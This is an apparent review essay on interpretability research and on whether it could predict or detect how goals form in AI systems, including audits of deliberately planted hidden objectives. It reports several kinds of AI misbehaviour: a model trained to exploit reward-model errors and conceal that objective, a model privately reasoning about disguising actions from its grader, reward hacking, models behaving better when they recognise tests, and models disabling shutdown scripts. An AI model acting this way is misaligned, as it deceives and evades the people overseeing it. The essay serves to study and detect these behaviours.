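The closest parallel to the maze edit in language models comes from research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such fine-tuning. They listed the features whose activity had risen most and steered with each. Strengthening one feature in particular made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models improved their answers. The texts that activated this feature most were largely quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature.

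Fine-tuning on different data seems to produce similar representations of misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, extracted a direction for misalignment from one fine-tuned model. Removing this direction also sharply reduced misaligned behaviour in versions of the model trained on different data. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen something the model had already learned in pretraining. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, support this. They compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning reused the neurons' existing functions.

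These results fit the persona selection account better than rival accounts, since the feature responds to a kind of character and not to insecure code. They are also causal evidence, unlike a probe's accuracy. But the misbehaviour is diffuse, as Betley and colleagues noted, and the feature makes a model's answers nastier on many subjects without directing them toward a particular outcome. Researchers have found an internal cause of a broad disposition, and training may produce such dispositions more often than definite goals.

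### A planted objective and four teams of auditors

To test whether interpretability can reveal an unknown objective, researchers need a model whose objective someone else knows. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model from Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its objective concerned reward models, the networks that imitate human judgements and assign the reward in much reinforcement learning.

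The team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained the model on synthetic memos, paper abstracts and other documents describing these errors, including a food blog that cited a fictional Oxford study. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit 47 of the errors. They used the other five as a test, because no training example showed the model exploiting them.

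The model began to exploit those five as well. If a prompt included a news article about a newly discovered error, such as overrating blocks of code, the model often exploited that too, more than when the article described the tastes of mathematicians or other groups. Versions not trained on the synthetic documents did this far less. Marks and colleagues therefore concluded that the model's objective was to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. They also trained it to hide this objective when questioned.

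Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then had up to three days to investigate. They had to explain why the model tended to end poems with a verse about the poem itself, one of the five untrained behaviours, and list other behaviours with the same cause. A team passed if it attributed the behaviour to errors in reward models and identified more than 90% of the 52. Three teams received the model's weights and its training data. About 450 of the 4.5 million pretraining texts, or 0.01%, were the synthetic documents.

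| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | One autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Autoencoder features and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find them | 14+ | 70+ |

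Team 1 was a single researcher in New York who finished before most of the Californian colleagues were awake, so the organisers made the others into a separate team. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the features that were active at the full stop. After checking almost 200, the researcher found one whose strongest activations in the training data were on the synthetic documents.

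Team 2 started by listing the model's odd behaviours. They found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject to add something reward models supposedly score highly, and followed it to similar features. One of these led them to training examples in which the organisers had mistakenly left the model's private reasoning. The team used a similar format to prefill answers, writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. When they put the behaviours they had collected into one prompt, the eighth most active feature was about reward-model errors.

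Team 3 had the weights but never used them. They began the model's replies with a supposed private note about what it should remember not to mention, and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and the Oxford study, which were obvious terms to search for in the data. By then the team had also found the documents by accident, because the model that wrote them often reused the same invented names, and one of these names appeared in both the reinforcement learning data and a synthetic document.

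Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. When the team asked the model to rate its own sycophancy, it gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10, but without the training data the team could not rule out that developers had trained each odd behaviour directly.

The times alone favour sparse autoencoders, but Marks and colleagues later weakened this conclusion themselves. They used Team 1's sentence as a query in an ordinary semantic search, in which a small, unrelated model looks for training texts with a similar meaning. A synthetic document ranked twentieth. The search does not examine the model under investigation, so it cannot reveal anything hidden inside it. Team 1's feature may likewise have responded only to text about AI systems behaving badly.

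The autoencoder did better than semantic search when given just an example of the misbehaviour, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate. It often led to the right documents, while semantic search usually failed. Steering with individual features also identified some that affected the behaviour, but often in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected, and they could not explain why. They conclude that interpretability can in principle help with audits, and that more blind trials are needed to establish whether it does in practice. All three successful teams relied on documents that spelled out the information behind the objective. If an objective arose from thousands of small influences, there would be no such document to find.

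### Later audits

*AuditBench* (2026) extended this approach to 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and used an AI agent as the investigator. Tools that worked well on their own often failed to help the agent, which performed best with tools that only questioned the model. Hidden behaviour was easier to expose when models had learned it from documents than from demonstrations, which suggests that the earlier game was indeed fairly easy.

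Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) got better results with a newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description. Auditing agents that could read these descriptions outperformed agents with other tools on a benchmark built around a deliberately misaligned model, and sometimes succeeded without the model's training data, which Team 4 could not do. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the vector, so a description can score well without being true. But the descriptions did become more informative during training, and the researchers checked their main findings by other means.

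Success outside planted tests came more slowly. In August 2025 Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he had no clear example of interpretability making AI safer. When an update made GPT-4o extremely flattering, OpenAI found and fixed the problem by studying behaviour and training, with no public sign that anyone examined the network's mechanisms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since used their method to diagnose problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team now investigates real incidents of misbehaviour. The team used to work mainly on breaking a whole network down into understandable parts, but over the past year it has put more effort into narrower questions that bear on safety within about 18 months.

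### Detecting awareness of the grader

One of those questions is whether a model is taking its grader into account without mentioning it. In April 2026, Anthropic described a large-scale check of internal activations during the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview. In a small number of training episodes, the activations indicated that the model was reasoning about how a grader would score its work, although this reasoning did not appear in its output. In one case, the reasoning included how to disguise certain actions from the grader. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, activations also indicated that the model was considering whether it was being tested.

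Later models more often show evaluation awareness that appears connected to their choices. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools examine each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness appears connected to something the model chose to do. Scores were 6 or more in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

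cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or by how much. A judge's opinion that two things are connected is not an experiment. Steering would provide one, since researchers could suppress the representation of being tested and see whether the model behaved worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour increased in some tests.

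Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect while a model is working. Developers could use such probes to find flawed training tasks quickly. The signal does not by itself establish why the model is cheating. For instance, a model might represent that an answer key is visible and copy from it out of habit, without pursuing a high score more generally. Awareness of a grader is also necessary but not sufficient for reward-seeking, because a model can represent what a grader rewards and disregard it. To test whether this awareness guides behaviour, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about the grader and observed whether its behaviour changed accordingly. Combining their method with probes would give more convincing evidence than either alone.

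### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed not to have a single understandable function, which made networks much harder to interpret. A well-known neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts on the same neurons. In 2023 an Anthropic team rated the interpretability of neurons from a small language model on a 14-point scale, and the median score was 0.

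In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped find a circuit that seemed to hide a car detector among dog neurons. Superposition would require a later part of the network to read that combination back out, and Cammarata now says that none does. After ordinary improvements to the image network's design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

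Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that appear to mix jobs began with one and expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". The percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on how a single job is defined, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

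Other studies use more exact tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron in another Qwen model. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used neurons to trace circuits.

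Anthropic's contribution was to look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), also by Shone and Dunlap, describes a neuron that is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

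Critics have focused on scale. Tigges and colleagues had silenced the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they studied on each word fragment, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss and counted how many neurons 23 open models needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each word fragment rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether the findings hold for those laboratories' unpublished designs, though some of the work probably carries over.

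Both sides could be right, because neurons that are individually clear may still be too numerous to follow together. For finding goals, the number of neurons matters more than how clear each one is. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a single fact in a model's answers usually requires altering many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact. A goal that affects behaviour in thousands of situations could easily involve more. The legible neurons in these studies mostly represent words, topics and things, and a complete list of them would not show which outcomes the model acts to bring about.

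### Several explanations for one network

A convincing description of a network's parts can be wrong, or can be one of many that fit. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, yet their features scored about as high on standard automated measures of interpretability as those of trained models, probably because text itself has structure that survives even a random transformation. A high score alone therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Features in the random models tended to correspond to particular words rather than abstract ideas, so researchers can still distinguish random models from trained ones by looking for abstraction.

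The same activations in a trained network can have several exact descriptions. Suppose an activation vector is x = (1, 1). One dictionary might describe it as 1 unit of "reward model", pointing along (1, 0), plus 1 unit of "error", pointing along (0, 1). Another might use a single diagonal feature, "reward-model errors", with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Both rebuild x perfectly. The penalty on total activity favours the second, because 1.41 is less than 2, but a smaller dictionary might have too few features to include the combined one. Whether the network "has" a concept of reward-model errors would then depend on the size of the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders trained on the same data and language model, but from different random starting points, shared only about 30% of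 their features.

Circuits have the same problem. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible explanation. For a simple logical task, they found dozens of sub-networks that each perfectly reproduced the whole network's behaviour, and many ways to interpret a single sub-network as a series of logical steps. Recording single ion channels helped pharmacologists with a similar ambiguity, but every part of a network is already visible, and the ambiguity is about how to describe the network.

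This matters less if all the explanations lead to the same predictions about what a model will do in new situations, because two dictionaries that do so are equally useful. It becomes a problem when their predictions match on every input researchers have tried but differ on the inputs researchers care about.

### Whose goal a representation describes

A representation of a goal inside a language model may describe a user, a grader or a character such as a ruthless executive, rather than the assistant. Marks and colleagues found a possible way to tell whether it describes the assistant. At the marker that opens the assistant's turn, 83 of a million features were active in more than 90% of ordinary conversations. Two of these features concerned errors in reward models and were active in 96% and 91% of the conversations, although the conversations were unrelated to that subject. The model seemed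 to have attached its knowledge of these errors to its representation of the assistant.

Marks and colleagues caution that they thought of this test only after noticing one of the features there. They also knew which features they were looking for, whereas an auditor would have to decide which of the 83 described an objective and which described something else, such as a polite tone. The same feature also becomes active when the model processes a document about reward models, so its activity could reflect only the model's information about them.

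A stronger test would combine suppression with substitution. If a representation is the system's own goal, removing it should stop the system from pursuing the outcome in many situations, and replacing it should redirect the system while leaving its skills intact. The maze agent passes part of this test for cheese. The toxic persona feature passes the suppression half, but it represents a disposition with no particular outcome. For language models, a natural addition would be Abel and Ho's criterion from animal experiments. After researchers edit the supposed goal, the model should find new ways to achieve the new goal, including ways that its training never paired with that goal.

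## Whether interpretability could explain how goals form

If a language model passed such a test, researchers would have good evidence of its goal at the time they examined it. To predict goals, they would also need the representation they had edited to keep governing behaviour in untested situations. And they would need to learn from that representation how training had produced the goal, because otherwise they could examine the next model only after training it.

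### Instruments and theories

A binding assay measures how tightly a drug attaches to a receptor. A chemist can run it on a thousand compounds without learning how strongly a tissue will respond to any of them, or what will happen if the tissue loses half its receptors. Receptor theory supplies the equations that relate binding and receptor number to response. Similarly, a thermometer can measure today's temperature to a hundredth of a degree, but predicting the effect of doubled carbon dioxide takes a climate model.

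Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering are instruments in this sense, since each measures or alters the state of a particular network. Testing a model of goal formation will require a reliable way to measure goals, just as checking the Pinatubo forecast required thermometers. But even a perfect measurement of one model's goal would not explain why its training pipeline produced that goal or show what a different pipeline would have produced.

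To use such a reading as evidence for a theory, researchers would have to repeat it on unfamiliar inputs, on earlier checkpoints to see when the structure formed, and on other training runs to rule out an accident of the random starting weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that an explanation of one checkpoint does not establish how the mechanism works at other stages of training or in independently trained models. Researchers would then have to change the training and see whether the structure changed as they expected. The theory itself would be a rule that predicts the reading from the training data and rewards.

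### Whether a structure keeps its role

The case for looking inside a network is that its algorithm determines what it does on new inputs. Consider a network that has learned to recognise properly nested brackets. It might check the nesting, or it might only check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. If no training example distinguishes the two rules, both score perfectly. The rules give different answers for the string "())(", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested. A researcher who found the counting rule inside the network could predict this mistake without testing the string.

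The structures that researchers identify have often failed to hold up on new inputs. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) gives two examples. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, but on a different data set the same neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months finding a group of neurons that seemed to handle one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but the group did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

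Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that a probe built from a few sparse-autoencoder features generally did not work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. The company's interpretability team had expected it to, because people could understand its parts.

A stricter standard for explanations would help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that match only a network's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps. For a network that checks nesting, the counting rule could match the outputs but not the steps. Even the stricter standard applies only to a stated range of inputs, so an explanation could meet it and still omit a mechanism that is inactive within that range but could take over outside it.

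Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations, explains only the network. People mostly use larger systems, in which the network uses tools, keeps notes or works with other agents. In July 2026, hundreds of agents adopted a hacking goal from another agent. Examining their weights beforehand could at most have shown that they were ready to adopt it.

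### How a structure formed

The best-studied example of a structure forming during training is the induction head, a component that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", the head finds the earlier sequence and makes the model more likely to predict "C". When researchers disable the head in a finished model, this ability weakens. As Barez and colleagues explain, this result shows that the finished model relies on the head, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

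In 2022, Olsson and colleagues looked for the cause of a sharp improvement in language models' ability to use earlier text. In saved checkpoints, they found that the improvement appeared together with circuits called induction heads, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. They then changed the network's design so that the same circuit could form within a single layer. One-layer models, which otherwise never develop the ability, now acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Because this experiment changed the conditions under which the circuit formed, it supports a claim about formation that studying only the finished model could not.

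Small networks that learn clock arithmetic often get every training problem right early on but stay near chance on new problems for a long time before suddenly improving, a pattern called "grokking". Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that a fully trained network used, then looked for it in checkpoints from earlier in training. They found that it had developed gradually, starting long before the network's performance on new problems improved.

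Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the size of a network's weights. Training in these experiments penalises large weights. A circuit that memorises answers needs larger weights the more examples it stores, while a circuit that computes the general rule needs about the same weights however many examples there are. Training should therefore favour the general rule above some critical number of examples and memorisation below it. They predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would go back to memorising if its training continued on too few examples, and they observed this when they ran the experiment.

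This explanation arguably falls outside mechanistic interpretability as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, because it relies on a hypothetical quantity, the efficiency of a circuit, rather than on parts that researchers can identify. That seems to be a reason to keep the definition loose, since a good account of how goals form might look more like this argument about efficiency than like a description of a circuit's parts.

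Researchers can already partly predict the character of language models. Chen and colleagues extracted a direction in a model's activations for a trait such as sycophancy. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the training data pointed in that direction, to flag data likely to instil the trait. Abahana and colleagues fitted a statistical model to measurements recorded during training, including how varied the language model's outputs were and how far it had drifted. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, the statistical model would rank the first as riskier about 82% of the time. Developers could use both methods, but each relies on an observed association and may fail with a new kind of training.

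Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. Researchers analyse a finished mechanism and then search old checkpoints for its beginnings, as Nanda and colleagues did. To get early warning of a goal, they would have to know what to search for before the goal existed. According to the survey, Biderman and colleagues want researchers to understand training well enough to predict important properties before it ends, identify when and why things go wrong, and guide a correction.

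### Fit and complexity in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, is the most mathematical attempt to provide such knowledge. It describes an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's weights and revises them as data arrive. The theory calculates which regions of weights end up with most of the probability, based on how well the weights in each region fit the data and how complex the solution there is.

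The measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define it by the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best one:

λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], as ε approaches 0

For a network with a single weight w and loss w², halving ε shrinks the range of acceptable weights to 71% of its former width, which gives λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the curve is flatter at the bottom, so the range shrinks only to 84% and λ = 1/4. A low λ means that many settings of the weights do almost equally well, and the theory treats such a solution as simple.

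Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with the regret, G, which is the gap between the best possible average return and the one the agent earns. After n episodes, each region of weights has a free energy of approximately

F = nG + λ log n

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose a simple policy (a way of choosing actions) has a regret of 0.1 and a λ of 30, while the policy developers want has a regret of 0 and a λ of 130.

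| Episodes | F, simple policy | F, wanted policy | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 307 | 898 | Simple |
| 5,000 | 756 | 1,107 | Simple |
| 9,100 | 1,183 | 1,185 | Almost equal |
| 20,000 | 2,297 | 1,287 | Wanted |

The penalty for poor fit increases with every episode and eventually outweighs the penalty for complexity, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The preference therefore switches suddenly, here at about 9,100 episodes.

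CoinRun's training levels could never have distinguished seeking coins from moving right. In this example, the data favour the wanted policy, but the learner selects the other policy until it has seen enough data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that even training data that perfectly specify the intended behaviour might produce a simplified version of it. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a learner could come to seek resources or control in this way, if one such habit is simpler to represent than a separate policy for each of many environments.

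Real networks learn by gradient descent, so Elliott and colleagues tested whether they behave similarly. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The mouse typically went through three stages. It first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and collected any cheese it could reach on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Stopping training in the second stage would therefore have produced a mouse that sought the corner. Regret fell abruptly at each change of stage, while the estimated complexity rose. Across 25 networks, the average estimate of λ was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

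The theory correctly predicted sudden improvements accompanied by jumps in complexity. It did not predict what the stages would be, and the researchers estimated λ from networks that had already reached them. The sequence of stages also depended on training details. With some settings that penalised delay less, the mouse skipped the second stage, which is the kind of thing a developer would want to know in advance.

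Results from language models and similar networks have the same strengths and gaps. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe networks that first approached a simple, general solution and later a more complex one that memorised the training tasks, which is the order the theory suggests. Changes in λ helped identify five stages in the development of a small language model.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes the first four stages. The model learned common pairs of word fragments, then longer patterns. It then began to form previous-token heads, and finally induction heads. Nobody determined what mainly changed in the fifth stage. Barez and colleagues write that no one has yet used λ to predict a transition. How closely gradient descent follows the idealised learner is also an open problem.

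### Choosing data to shape a network

Wang and Murfet use the same mathematics to choose training data. They estimate how giving more weight to each kind of example would shift chosen measurements of a network's structure, and collect the results in a table, χ. A small change in the data, dh, should then change the structure by

dμ = χ dh

To produce a desired change, they solve this equation for dh. For example, if 1% more of some kind of text moves a measurement by 0.2 units, moving it by 1 unit should take about 5% more. The equation holds only for small changes, so large ones may need repeated measurement.

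Wang and Murfet used this method to make the circuit containing induction heads form earlier, later or not at all in a language model with 3 million parameters. They also trained networks on the bracket task, where the nesting rule and the counting rule both give perfect scores. Among equally accurate solutions, the theory favours the less complex one, which has the lower λ. Wang and Murfet therefore reweighted the examples to make the unwanted rule more complex relative to the other, and this changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule.

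This is close to what a model of goal formation should do, because the researchers used a calculation about the data to change what the next networks learned. But they could measure how the examples affected each rule only in networks that had already learned it. Developers who want to prevent an unknown goal have no such network to measure. The method also changed how often networks learned each rule, but did not guarantee either one. A rule about brackets is also much simpler than a goal.

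### Modelling motives without opening the network

Proponents of developmental cognitive interpretability, a research programme from 2026, describe a system by a few quantities that they interpret as motives, preferences or beliefs, and try to predict how each stage of training changes these quantities. They do not need to find the quantities in the weights. The worked example is the method that Brown and Young applied to maze agents. The programme rests on four assumptions, and the evidence for them in language models is uneven.

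| Assumption | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|
| Behaviour in unfamiliar situations has some structure | Good in many areas, though some behaviours appear only under narrow conditions |
| A few understandable quantities capture that structure | Partial: simple models of choice fit some preferences |
| Information about training is enough to predict how those quantities change | No direct test |
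| Relationships learned from similar systems hold for new pipelines and new situations | No direct test |

The assumptions that would make prediction possible have not been tested. Scaling laws give them some indirect support, but a loss is much simpler than a set of motives. The proponents have begun work on language models that developers train to have particular character traits, which they test with forced choices between values.

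Some researchers avoid the network's internals, partly because they doubt that the most ambitious interpretability will arrive in time. As a result, they may be unable to distinguish a model that behaves well to pass its tests from one with good motives. They use the training history as extra evidence, since two models that behave alike now may have been trained in ways that make different motives likely. This helps only if the link from training to motives is already well established. Internal measurements could provide an independent check, much as direct counts of receptors helped pharmacologists test the operational model of agonism.

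### Diagnosis without a theory

Much of the enthusiasm for interpretability is about diagnosing problems in models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compared the tool researchers need to a highly accurate MRI scanner. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment. Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on having such a tool within 5 to 10 years, and that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

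A doctor can find and treat a tumour without knowing what caused it. Similarly, a reliable scan of an AI model would be valuable even if nobody could explain how its goals form. But the scan would come after at least some of the training, and if developers kept adjusting the model until the scan found no problems, they might select for problems that the scan misses. Amodei also worries that AI is advancing too quickly for interpretability to mature in time.

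Google DeepMind's interpretability team has lowered its ambitions further by giving up on reverse-engineering whole networks. It now starts from practical problems and uses the simplest method that works. It measures progress on "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuild a network's activations, and concluded that this accuracy was a poor guide to whether the method was useful.

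In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. When the researchers suppressed this recognition by steering, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about the network. In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. DeepMind's researchers didn't need to examine its activations to find out why. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority over shutdown. Once they stated clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied.

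These successes make a good case for practical work, but both concern behaviour that a model was already showing. Leo Gao, whose argument Barez and colleagues summarise, defends the more ambitious aim, arguing that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures in future systems. Gao proposes starting with loose measures of how faithful an explanation is and tightening them as methods improve. DeepMind's team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not claim that such work should stop. It would welcome results from singular learning theory if they verifiably work on useful tasks. A model of goal formation could meet that standard by correctly predicting how a change in training will alter an AI system's behaviour.

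### Whether networks are too complex to explain

An article in AI Frontiers makes a broader objection. It notes that meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists do not explain decisions neuron by neuron. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, so it argues that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would omit the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If a paragraph could capture what a model does, developers could presumably make the model far smaller. The article recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead, and calls the returns from interpretability so far roughly nonexistent.

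The weather example supports a weaker conclusion than the article draws from it. Climate models also ignore individual molecules, using large grid boxes instead, but they are still mechanistic. The objection is strong against explaining a network neuron by neuron, but weaker against a mechanistic model whose parts are patterns of activity, motives or groups of similar solutions.

The argument about size also applies more to a finished network than to how it forms. The rule for updating weights fits on a few lines, even though it can produce a very complicated result. However, a model of goal formation would also need a usable summary of the training data. Brown and Young could summarise their data by colour and shape, but nobody has an equivalent summary for trillions of words. The point about rare cases is harder to answer. Climate models predict the global average well but miss some regional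 trends. A model of goal formation could similarly predict a system's usual behaviour but miss the unusual situation in which it does serious harm.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach, but they argue against relying on trial and error. They point to steam engines, which engineers built before anyone understood thermodynamics. As the engines ran at higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and safety came to depend on better theory. The comparison is fair but limited, because engineers could study one exploded boiler before building the next, and a serious failure of a very capable AI system might not leave that opportunity.

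The hope that people can understand neural networks rests on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good explanations. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. A network can generalise only by exploiting regularities in its data, so there should be some structure to find. But a zip file also exploits regularities, and it is no easier to understand than the original file. A network might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to its behaviour but have no workable translation into human terms. They offer no argument that the conjecture is true, and say that interpretability researchers should consider changing course if someone refutes even the weak form.

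Understanding a network's concepts and predicting its goals are partly separate problems. People might understand every concept in a finished model and still be unable to predict the next model's goals, for instance if small chance events early in training determine which of two goals it learns. Prediction can also succeed without that understanding, as when Brown and Young predicted their maze agents' preferences without working out what the agents' 4.8 million weights were computing.

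## What validating a goal-formation model would require

Brown and Young could test their predictions because maze agents take little compute to train and it is easy to see which object each one reaches. A developer deciding whether to release a frontier system would need an equally clear test, with a passing standard agreed before anyone knew the result. Drug regulators have already dealt with a similar problem with the heart-rhythm model, and much of what they wrote applies to learned goals.

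### Principles from drug safety

The principles come from chemistry, where in 2004 the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, set out five for models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure. They are a defined endpoint, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of predictive accuracy and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation. Li and colleagues adapted them to heart-risk models, dropping the words "if possible" and adding a sixth principle, that modellers should quantify their uncertainty.

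The endpoint is the outcome that the model predicts, and it has to suit the decision being made. A lengthened QT interval is related to torsade de pointes, but a regulator deciding what a drug's label should say about torsade needs a prediction of torsade. For AI, "alignment" is too vague to be an endpoint. A developer deciding whether to let a coding agent work unsupervised might use the share of cases in which the agent breaks a rule when it cannot finish its task otherwise. Such behaviour is also a safer endpoint than a goal read from activations, since Friedman and Duede consider the methods for reading desires from a network's internals too fragile.

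Even a behavioural endpoint can mislead if its name implies a goal that the behaviour doesn't establish. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments in which AI systems sabotaged their own shutdown, apparently to preserve themselves. A later investigation traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. A goal-formation model that predicted a self-preservation goal would have predicted the sabotage correctly despite being wrong about the goal.

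An unambiguous algorithm covers every step from the raw measurements to the final prediction, and Li and colleagues expect modellers to publish all of it, together with their data. In AI it would include the rules for describing a training pipeline, the equations, and the method for scoring the finished system's behaviour. The scoring method is easy to overlook. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same set of answers from fine-tuned models with different AI judges and slightly different cut-offs, the rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A prediction of 8% could have been much too high or much too low, depending on the judge and cut-off.

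A model's domain of applicability depends on mechanisms as well as procedures. A laboratory might test a new drug exactly as the heart model requires, but if the drug stops hERG channels from reaching the cell surface instead of blocking them, the model's prediction could still be unreliable. Similarly, a goal-formation model built from systems that worked alone would not cover a system that adopts goals from other agents.

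Measurements also vary between laboratories, so Li and colleagues suggest that each laboratory first test a set of reference drugs to set its own thresholds between risk groups. With eight drugs and four currents, this takes 32 measurements. Afterwards, the laboratory needs to test only one control drug with each new submission, which takes four measurements. AI developers could do something similar by running a few standard training pipelines on their own software before applying someone else's goal-formation model.

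The main safeguard for accuracy is the frozen test that the heart model went through. The pass marks depend on the consequences of a wrong prediction. A goal-formation model that helps a developer choose between two data mixtures can have lower pass marks than one used to decide whether a system may run a power grid.

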